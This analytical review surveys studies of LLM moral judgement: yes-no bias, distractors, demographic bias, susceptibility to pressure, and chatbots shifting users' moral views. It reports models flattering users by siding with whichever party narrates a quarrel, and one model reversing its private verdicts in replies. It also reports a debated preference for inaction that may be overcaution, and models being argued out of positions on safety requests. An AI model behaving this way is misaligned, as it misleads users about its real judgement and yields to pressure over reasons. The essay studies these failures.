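*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. A model's "no" might therefore reflect disapproval, or it might reflect a bias toward the word "no" or toward whichever option comes last.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these causes. He put 20 dilemmas, nearly all from the materials of Cheung and colleagues, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials, most of them in July and August 2026. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning before the answer, which gave 23 configurations. Each was asked whether it approved of an action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. A simple measure of bias is

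$$d = P(\text{yes to "approve?"}) - P(\text{no to "oppose?"})$$

A consistent judge has a $d$ of 0, and one that always answers "no" has a $d$ of −1. Huang calculated $d$ once with the instruction to answer "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". Half the sum of the two scores measures the effect of the word itself, and half their difference measures the effect of its position in the instruction.

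With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, which means that it answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time. When "no" came first, its score was about −0.49, or "no" about 75 per cent of the time. The word pull was therefore −0.70 and the position pull −0.21. (More than half of this model's sets of answers were incomplete because some replies didn't fit the required format, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

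Huang also had the models answer with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied which letter stood for which answer. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no clear preference for either verdict, so its apparent disapproval had come from the word "no" and where it appeared on the page. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased with yes and no, but with neutral labels it gave the affirmative answer about 71 per cent of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing.

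That hidden preference for the affirmative depended heavily on the wording. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions about opposite actions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the preference became small enough that it could have been due to chance. This version of the test is also the best check on whether the original finding holds in newer models. Huang ran it on three newer models with reasoning turned off, using question pairs from the earlier study or written in the same style. The table shows how often each model's two answers were consistent.

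| Model | Told to answer "yes or no" | Told to answer "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 52% |

With the "yes or no" wording, both answers were "no" in every inconsistent pair from the two Claude models and in most of Luna's. The earlier finding therefore holds in these three models, and the bias looks far worse in the Claude models than in the four that Cheung and colleagues tested. But swapping two words fixed most of the problem for Haiku, which suggests that the bias had little to do with its moral views.

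The finding doesn't extend to every new model. On the approve and oppose questions, GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no bias with reasoning off but leaned towards "yes" with it on. Claude Opus 5 had clear biases without reasoning and only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting. Reasoning also moved Sonnet 4.5's score closer to zero, from −0.91 to roughly −0.2. Neither a later release date nor a larger size predicted which models would do well.

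A low score can also be misleading. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each action was, to estimate a model's lean $\theta$ from −1 to 1 without using yes or no. He then fitted a curve to the chance that it endorses the action when the wording pushes for or against it:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the push and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its lean changes. Suppose $m$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1. If the model is undecided ($\theta=0$), it endorses the action 88 per cent of the time under one wording and 12 per cent under the other. If it leans strongly towards the action ($\theta=0.8$), it endorses it more than 99 per cent of the time under both, so a test of only easy cases would miss the bias. Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased partly because it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The bias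 mainly affects close cases, such as a nearly tied choice between two kidney patients, where people's answers are also least steady.

When Huang let 21 of the configurations answer in their own words, they chose a course of action in 97.5 per cent of their replies. Two other models read the replies and never gave the same one opposite verdicts. The verdicts also correlated strongly with the configurations' ratings (median 0.87). The configurations seem to have fairly coherent views of the dilemmas, but forcing them to answer "yes" or "no" distorts those views. That is reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot for advice in ordinary prose, but less so for a company that uses a model to approve or reject thousands of cases with a single word.

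Huang had no new human participants, so his results show how the models' yes-no bias has changed but not how it now compares with people's. His decomposition doesn't measure omission bias.

### Irrelevant stories

An unpleasant experience can also influence an unrelated moral judgment. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories before moral questions. The stories described something pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They tested three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) and GPT-4.1.

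Unpleasant stories generally made the models choose worse actions and judge other people more harshly. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, they lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by an average of more than 30 percentage points. But every kind of story made Llama do worse, including the pleasant ones. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the models' probability of choosing the right action by at most a little over 10 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from having extra text to read rather than from the mood of the stories.

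The results for Qwen are better evidence of an emotional effect. Unpleasant stories made it more than 15 points more likely than neutral ones did to call everyday actions wrong. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, showed no significant change when judging other people's actions, though unpleasant stories did affect its own choices in the clear-cut cases. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them worse. Letting them reason first reduced the effect.

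Qwen's written reasoning suggests one explanation. After a story about a messy roommate, the reasoning included a guess that the user might be in a bad mood and so less inclined to behave well. The model was predicting what a person would do rather than working out what they should do. A model trained on human writing could easily make that mistake, since many stories show people behaving badly after a bad day.

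Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments on people, in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less helpful. Critics dispute how well such experiments were done. The experiments also measured different behaviour from the tests on models, and Shaw's group didn't test any of its 60 stories and pictures on people. We therefore can't say whether a foul smell influences GPT-4.1 more or less than it influences a person.

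### Who the case is about

Bias over the race or sex of the people in a dilemma is more serious, because it is also discrimination. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (2025) tested nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on four dilemmas. It varied seven characteristics that discrimination rules commonly cover, both singly and in all 21 possible pairs. Each model gave 5,600 answers, an average of 50 for each combination of dilemma and characteristics. Testing pairs matters because a model might treat women and Black people fairly on average and still treat Black women unfairly. But the experiment included no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have been fairer.

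Newer models can differ sharply in how biased they are. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) counts how often a model decides for and against members of a group. In one of its harder settings, DeepSeek V3.2 decided in favour of Hispanic people 8.2 per cent of the time and against them 31.5 per cent of the time, a net bias of about 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest net bias against any of the five groups was about 5 points, within the margins of error.

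*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of ten models, including Claude Fable 5. One experiment asks whether it would be acceptable to torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model rated each version 50 times on a seven-point scale. Since only the victim's sex changes, a reliable difference between the ratings is hard to justify. The ratings should also be compared with people's, because many people might object more strongly to torturing one sex than the other.

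### Is it a mistake to prefer inaction?

The case against the models in Cheung's studies rests largely on omission bias. Some philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, a model that is more reluctant than the public to cause harm may be making better judgments.

This defence covers only some of the results, because it concerns harmful actions, and Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Leaving a call in order to help a roommate, for example, harms nobody in the relevant sense. The difference between causing and allowing harm also doesn't explain why a model would nearly always help when helping means staying put, but only half the time when it means getting up.

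Caution better explains those cases. A chatbot hears one side of a story and can't check it. If it talks a user into quitting a job or reporting a colleague, the user may not be able to undo the result. What a user is already doing is also weak evidence that they have a reason for it, perhaps one they didn't mention. A friend with so little information might reasonably hesitate to recommend a change.

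But sensible caution depends on the risks. An adviser who cares about irreversible harm should urge action when waiting is more dangerous, for instance when a friend has stopped answering messages after talking about suicide. An adviser with a general preference for inaction would get such cases wrong. The published results show how often models favoured inaction but not whether they did so more when acting was riskier, so they don't distinguish sensible caution from a general preference for inaction. The larger omission bias therefore counts against the models only to the extent that it exceeds what caution would justify, which nobody has measured.

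Yes-no bias has no comparable defence. A neutral person can truthfully say that they neither approve nor oppose leaving the call, but they must still either leave or stay. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave and when asked whether to stay has given the wrong advice once, whichever choice is right. A user can catch this by asking the question both ways. Omission bias is harder to catch, because a model that always favours doing nothing gives the same advice under either wording. To notice it, the user would have to describe a reversed situation in which the other option is already under way.

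## Who is easier to talk out of a moral judgment?

Rewording a question can change a verdict by accident, but people also try to change each other's verdicts on purpose. Suppose a doctor decides that patient A should get a kidney because A has waited six years, and a colleague objects. The doctor should reconsider if the colleague shows that a clerk made a mistake and A has waited only two years. But the doctor learns very little if the colleague just insists that any sensible doctor would choose patient B.

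A more useful measure than the number of changed verdicts would be the difference

$$P(\text{change}\mid\text{good reason})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{mere pressure})$$

where a good reason is one that ought to change the verdict. A doctor who never changes a verdict scores 0, and so does one who gives way to everybody. The best possible score is 1. The line between reasons and pressure isn't perfectly sharp, because the fact that experienced doctors disagree with you is some evidence that you are wrong. But most studies count changes without sorting the reasons for them, so they can't tell a good listener from a pushover.

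### Contradictory advice and reversed answers

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and some of its answers were for the sacrifice and some were against it. US participants then read one of these answers and judged one version of the trolley problem, either flipping the switch or pushing a stranger off a bridge.

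The advice affected judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor" made little difference. Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, so many had underestimated its influence.

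Whichever answer is right, one group ended up further from it than the other. But the study had no group without advice, so it can't show whether both kinds of advice moved people or only one did. The analysis also included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. People who skimmed the text were probably less affected, so the influence on an ordinary reader would be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

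In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed that people will argue against their own view without hearing any advice. The researchers asked 160 passers-by in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), then to read out and explain some of their answers. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, reversing two of the statements but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

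Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Fifty-three per cent also defended one so clearly that three independent raters all thought they held the opposite of their original view. Strong opinions gave limited protection, since participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9.

Nobody had given these people a reason to change their minds or pressured them to do so. They had only a sheet of paper in their own handwriting, which is normally good evidence of what one thinks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily people produce reasons for a view they believe is theirs than of how easily others can persuade them. Hall and colleagues also suggest that some flexibility may be a virtue on questions as complicated as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, one of their topics. People may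 also partly retain their original view. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the trick with political statements in Argentina, and people were less confident about the reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

### How long a conversation's influence lasts

Someone who changes a moral judgment after a conversation but reverts the next day may only have been polite. To test whether changes last, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge the same 20 dilemmas three times. Participants first answered alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with GPT-4o before answering, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. For some participants, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue from deontology, which judges acts by moral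 rules. For the others, it argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being.

In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome overall. In the other half it wouldn't, so both theories reject it. The standard way of separating the two leanings starts from how often a person rejects the harm in each half:

$$U = P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm doesn't pay}) - P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm pays})$$

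$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm pays})}{1-U}$$

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where it doesn't lead to a better overall outcome, and in five of the ten where it does, has a utilitarian score $U$ of 0.4 and a deontological score $D$ of 0.83.

Each version of GPT-4o raised the score it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the deontological gap had shrunk by about two fifths, to 0.53, and the utilitarian gap by about a quarter, to 0.73, although the paper's abstract describes the decay as slight.

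Participants had discussed the same dilemmas that the researchers used to test them, so they may have remembered arguments about those cases rather than adopted a new principle. To partly address this objection, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked 274 people about 11 policies that GPT-4o had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The rule-based version again made people more deontological, and in the paper's statistical model that shift was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy. The utilitarian version had no such effect. However, the researchers randomly assigned the conversations, not the moral leanings, so the evidence that leanings affect votes is weaker than the evidence for the shift in leanings.

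Much shorter conversations can also change moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work. A chatbot then spent five minutes steering each person towards leniency if their rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and towards strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and then to 6.81. In a smaller group of 26, ratings it had tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had chatted with them about cats and dogs.

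The design makes the lasting effect hard to measure, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Teng and colleagues checked for this. Equally high ratings in the control condition didn't fall over the five minutes of conversation, so the immediate effect seems real, but they did fall over the next two weeks. The checks compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but the lasting effect depends on comparing the first with the third.

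It is also unclear whether the participants got worse at judging. The chatbot was instructed to raise relevant considerations, such as a person's motives or the harm they could have foreseen, and a good judge responds to those. But it chose a side based on the participant's rating, not the merits of the case, so it could urge one participant to judge a manager strictly and the next to judge the same manager leniently. A human discussion partner might have been just as persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds too little evidence to say whether models or people are generally more persuasive.

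### Claimed experts and majorities

The largest test of models on this question applies pressure without giving any reasons. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) put 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions to nine models. Each question had two options, one of which its source benchmark marked correct. They then added a note claiming that experts, or a large majority of respondents, had chosen one of the options. The strongest version cited "award-winning authorities". They varied the note's source, strength and direction, along with the general instructions, and collected 972,000 responses.

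A change was helpful if the model had started with the wrong answer and switched when the note recommended the right one. It was harmful if the model had started with the right answer and abandoned it when the note recommended the wrong one. Kim and Flanigan summarise a model's behaviour with the ratio

$$A=\frac{P(\text{switch}\mid\text{wrong at first, note recommends the right answer})}{P(\text{switch}\mid\text{right at first, note recommends the wrong answer})}$$

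A model that accepts corrections and resists being misled has a ratio well above 1. The table gives results for the strongest notes. The averages in the last column are averages of the nine models' ratios.

| | Correct before any note | Helpful changes | Harmful changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, average | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral, average | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |
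| GPT-4o, factual | 84.7% | 20.9% | 6.4% | 3.26 |
| GPT-4o, moral | 48.6% | 15.3% | 13.1% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini, moral | 47.9% | 62.4% | 68.2% | 0.92 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that on moral questions, models follow pressure equally often whether it improves or worsens their answer. The first column gives a strong reason to doubt this: the models got 50.3 per cent of the moral answers right, about what random guessing between two options would produce.

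If coin tosses decided the benchmark's answers, a perfect moral judge would be "right" on a random half of the questions and "wrong" on the other half. In both halves, the note would recommend the option the judge had rejected. Since the halves don't otherwise differ, the judge would give way equally often in both, and the ratio would be about 1. The same would be true of a foolish judge. We should therefore expect a ratio near 1 whenever the benchmark's answers are unrelated to a model's own judgments, however sensitive the model is to right and wrong.

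The benchmark's moral answers do seem to be unrelated to the models' judgments. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the best score, 53.4 per cent, although it came last on the factual questions. In one of the paper's own checks, at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer to 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, whereas nine models choosing by coin toss would agree that closely on only about 360. Yet the models' answers to those 1,349 questions matched the benchmark just 51 per cent of the time. The models evidently had something in common that the benchmark didn't capture, which could have been a moral outlook or merely a habit such as preferring the first option.

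Kim and Flanigan also repeated the analysis for the models' high-confidence answers and for questions on which the models agreed. These checks address the concern that the questions were too difficult or ambiguous, but they use the same benchmark answers, so they can't remove the problem. Because accuracy was at chance, the data can't show whether models can tell good moral pressure from bad. A better test would use moral questions that the models answer well above chance without a note.

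Unsupported endorsements swayed some models much more than others. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 per cent of its "right" moral answers and Llama 3.1 70B only 10 per cent. Telling models not to conform to outside opinion without evidence cut harmful changes on moral questions from 37 to 16 per cent on average, but it cut helpful changes by almost as much. Asking models to reason briefly before answering raised harmful changes to 51 per cent. This is surprising because *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and models built for reasoning were harder to persuade.

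### Siding with whoever tells the story

A user can also influence a verdict without arguing, by being the one who describes the quarrel. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum. When the forum's users had judged the narrator at fault, models cleared the narrator in 42 per cent of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 per cent.

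A model might disagree with Reddit for good reasons, so the researchers' method also includes a test that doesn't rely on Reddit users' verdicts. It presents the same conflict from each party's point of view. A model shows moral sycophancy if it sides with the user whichever side the user is on, for example by clearing Anna when she complains about Ben and clearing Ben when he complains about Anna. *FIGS* (2026) criticises some of the method's other scores for treating warmth as sycophancy, but regards this paired test as more direct.

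*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that clearing both parties requires inconsistent moral judgments. This is true on the forum, where "not the asshole" means that the other person is to blame. But a model may use the phrase more loosely, and sometimes neither party has done anything very wrong. Each narrator may also leave out awkward details, so a model that clears both may be too trusting rather than too eager to please. In either case, the two people can still each show the other a favourable verdict.

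Two newer studies suggest that trust isn't the whole explanation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) varied the chatbot's persona in 1,591 pairs of matching stories. The chatbot cleared both sides in 25 per cent of pairs with no special persona, 19 per cent with an objective one and 63 per cent with a strongly sycophantic one. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' private assessments of a user's behaviour with their replies to that user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 privately found the user at fault in 94 per cent of cases but reversed 27.7 per cent of those verdicts in its replies, the lowest rate of the seven.

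People also take sides, but the human figures here come from strangers voting on a public forum. A fair comparison would include people speaking directly to the narrator, since friends often soften their verdicts too.

### Steadier verdicts, same favouritism

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that moral sycophancy is just another kind of unsteadiness, which training a model to be consistent might cure. The three Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The researchers hoped learning to argue well would help it judge well.

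| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Clears both parties to a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, writing "must" and "should" more often, and the order of the options affected it less than half as much as before. But it was still about as likely to take the narrator's side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may learn to rely on the most readily available premise, which is whatever the user has just said.

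Sycophancy can be reduced. Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, lowered it to 26.8 per cent and order flips to 2.1 per cent. But they also made the model accept the user's framing in 29 per cent of posts, replacing one weakness with another. The study is good evidence that a model with a low flip rate can still show strong favouritism, but weak evidence about larger models, because it trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once.

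### Ten rounds of argument

The studies of models so far mostly test a single reply. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models from different companies argue with each other for ten rounds about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. Each model chose between two positions before and after the conversation. GPT-5 changed its choice 54.7 per cent of the time after a debate and up to 72.7 per cent of the time when the other model used a persuasion technique. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9 per cent and up to 29.3 per cent. Most of the change came early in the conversation.

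Reading alone has a smaller effect. After models read long political texts, 7 to 27 per cent of their answers to political questions changed. In both settings, the models' actions also changed, such as which tool they chose for a task.

These figures don't show whether the models gave way too easily, because nobody rated the arguments. They also combine moral dilemmas with safety requests, where the models had initially disagreed about whether to help the user. And some of the changes might have happened without any persuasion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on controversial claims, asking eight unrelated questions before the final check. Llama 3.1 8B changed its position and kept the new one in 87 per cent of trials without a persuasion tactic, but in only 66 to 81 per cent of trials with one. For GPT-4.1 nano, the tactics raised the rate from 52 per cent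 to between 63 and 69. Without such a baseline, ordinary instability is easy to mistake for persuasion. In the Reddit dilemmas, for example, the persuasive cues had only slightly more effect than a remark about the weather.

### The same arguments for people and models

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses another Reddit forum, ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They then had eight models, including GPT-5.5, read each reply in the role of the poster and report whether it had changed their view. About 45 per cent of the posts made claims about value rather than fact or policy.

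The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which model and poster agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa, 0.178, which means it agreed with the posters about 59 per cent of the time. The lowest, for GPT-4o-mini, was 0.079, or about 54 per cent. Claims about value made no clear difference. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people more often than they persuaded the models, while appeals that included the writer's credentials or experience worked better on the models.

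The models also differed in how often they accepted the replies. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent and GLM-4.7 about 32 per cent. These rates can't be meaningfully compared with the human figure of 50 per cent, because the researchers fixed that figure by pairing each successful reply with a failure. The models' rates also depend on the task. When Gemini had to predict as an outsider whether the poster would change their mind, it predicted a change for only about 20 per cent of the same replies.

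More importantly, the people were reporting their own opinions, while the models were playing assigned roles. The posters had also volunteered to hear objections, so they may have been unusually open-minded. No published study seems to have given people and models the same arguments about the same moral questions and recorded how their own verdicts changed. So there is no good evidence on whether people or models are easier to talk out of a moral judgment. Anyone who argues that humans should make moral decisions because chatbots give in to pressure still needs to show that humans would give in less.

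The experiment by Krügel and colleagues would be simple to extend. People and current models could judge the two trolley dilemmas, read the same six pieces of advice, and judge again. To distinguish judges who change their minds for good reasons from those who give in to any pushback, researchers could add replies that correct a fact, replies that only claim expert support, and arguments that philosophers had rated for quality without knowing which verdict the judge had given.

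Even if people and models changed their verdicts equally often, the consequences would differ. Talking a chatbot into a bad verdict normally affects only that conversation, but a chatbot can talk many people into one, and some of them may still hold the view two weeks later.

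## Do models share the public's values, reasons and doubts?

A chatbot can influence many people's moral views, so it matters how far its verdicts differ from theirs. Suppose 60 of 100 people would give a donor kidney to patient A, mostly because A has waited longest, and 40 would give it to patient B. A model that chooses A agrees with the majority's verdict, but it shares their reasons only if it chose A for the long wait rather than, say, because A drinks less. If it chooses A every time, it also doesn't reproduce the public's split or the doubts of people who thought the two patients were nearly tied. Most studies compare only verdicts or ratings, and even agreement on those is easy to overstate.

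### How a high correlation can mislead

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that Danica Dillion and colleagues, who later compared GPT-4o with Appiah, found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. The maximum is 1, but a high correlation doesn't show that GPT-3.5 judged almost exactly as people do. It shows only that the two sets of ratings closely follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The invented ratings below run from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

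| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 3.5 |
| Taking a new route to work | 0 | 0.5 |
| Breaking a promise to help a friend move | −2 | −2.5 |
| Stealing from a charity box | −3 | −4 |

Each of the model's ratings is 1.5 times the people's rating plus half a point, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though the ratings differ on every item. The correlation is 1 whenever the model's rating $y$ and the people's rating $x$ are related by $y = a + bx$ with $b$ positive, however large the gaps between them are.

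Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found much the same pattern in real ratings, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

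Grizzard's team also found that one model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. This comparison seems unfair because the human ratings are averages, which include fractions that no single person would give. A person rating 60 situations on a nine-point scale couldn't use more than nine scores either. The gaps between the models' ratings and the human ones are better evidence, though their importance depends on how the ratings are used. They matter little to someone who only wants to know whether an act is wrong, but a company that used the models' ratings to set penalties would punish people more harshly than the public thinks they deserve.

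### Recognising moral language

A model has to recognise a moral concern before it can weigh it as people do. Many researchers classify these concerns with moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. The theory originally had five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a call to stand with the troops because they sacrifice everything appeals to loyalty.

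Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick detect such appeals in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Nearly 700 people had already labelled these texts, producing more than 250,000 annotations, and they often disagreed. A majority vote would have hidden that disagreement, so the researchers estimated each annotator's reliability together with the probable true labels. The probability that text $i$ really belongs in category $k$ is

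$$\Pr(z_i=k)\propto \pi_k\prod_j \theta_{jk,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the category is and $\theta_{jk,y_{ij}}$ is the chance that annotator $j$ would give the label they gave if $k$ were the truth. Suppose 30 per cent of texts appeal to loyalty, and each annotator notices such an appeal half the time but imagines one only 5 per cent of the time. One annotator reports loyalty in a text and two don't. A majority vote would say that the text has none, but the formula gives a 54 per cent chance that it does, because these annotators miss real appeals far more often than they imagine false ones.

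By this standard, the models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4 per cent of moral appeals on average, compared with 52.7 per cent for people, and reported one that wasn't there 16.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent for people. The models did worse at judging whether a text had any moral content at all. On tweets they ranked near the middle, and on the Reddit comments DeepSeek and Llama ranked below all six human coders. GPT-5 mini, tested on the news articles, was only about average at detecting authority, loyalty and sanctity.

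The "true" labels here are a refined consensus, so a high rank means that a model agrees with the pooled evidence of many people more closely than most individuals do. The result is impressive, but the task is closer to recognising moral appeals in a text than to making value judgments. A model could recognise every appeal to loyalty and still give loyalty much less weight than the public does.

### Rewording the scenario

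*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, the study that asked about campaigns to free prisoners, changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios behind Dillion's high correlation, sometimes by altering a single letter. The researchers had 374 people rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 to 4. The table gives four examples, with the original's rating first.

| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
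|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | running on the course to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | into a busy intersection | 3.3 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 3.6 |

On the original scenarios, the four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the new versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points, while the models' moved by between 0.4 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 1.25 points (Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments). The models seem to have responded to the familiar words, since no moral theory would make it wrong to run a marathon on its course.

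Many people also seem to have missed the change in one scenario, since their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was 1.8. Other new versions were absurd, such as shutting an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed widely about many of these, and their average ratings were often close to zero, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve. The models are also old, and two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were cheap even when they were new. The study shows that agreement on well-known cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show how much agreement would drop for a leading model today.

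### The same verdict for different reasons

A verdict doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two people might condemn the same lie, one because it breaks trust and the other because it causes pain. They will disagree about a lie that hurts nobody.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences of this kind in 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of items, about as often as two of the human annotators agreed with each other (88.1 per cent). On 300 of the items, the people and models also chose reasons for their verdicts from the same fixed lists.

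People's and models' reasons differed most when they judged whether an excuse was reasonable. In one item, someone says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. The three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people's most common choice was "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. People cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and the models cited it much less.

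The models' answer at the toll booth is defensible, since stealing a car is wrong. Several of them gave an answer that is harder to defend about a person who won't walk the dog because they walked him yesterday. All three people called this excuse irrelevant, but these models called it morally wrong, which seems harsh for a poor excuse.

To compare lists of moral principles, the researchers used the Jaccard index,

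$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which divides the number of principles that both judges chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge cites harm and respect and the other cites harm and honesty, $J$ is one third. For everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two leading models. So a model's reasons differed from a person's only slightly more than another person's did. The models' similarity to one another is more unusual.

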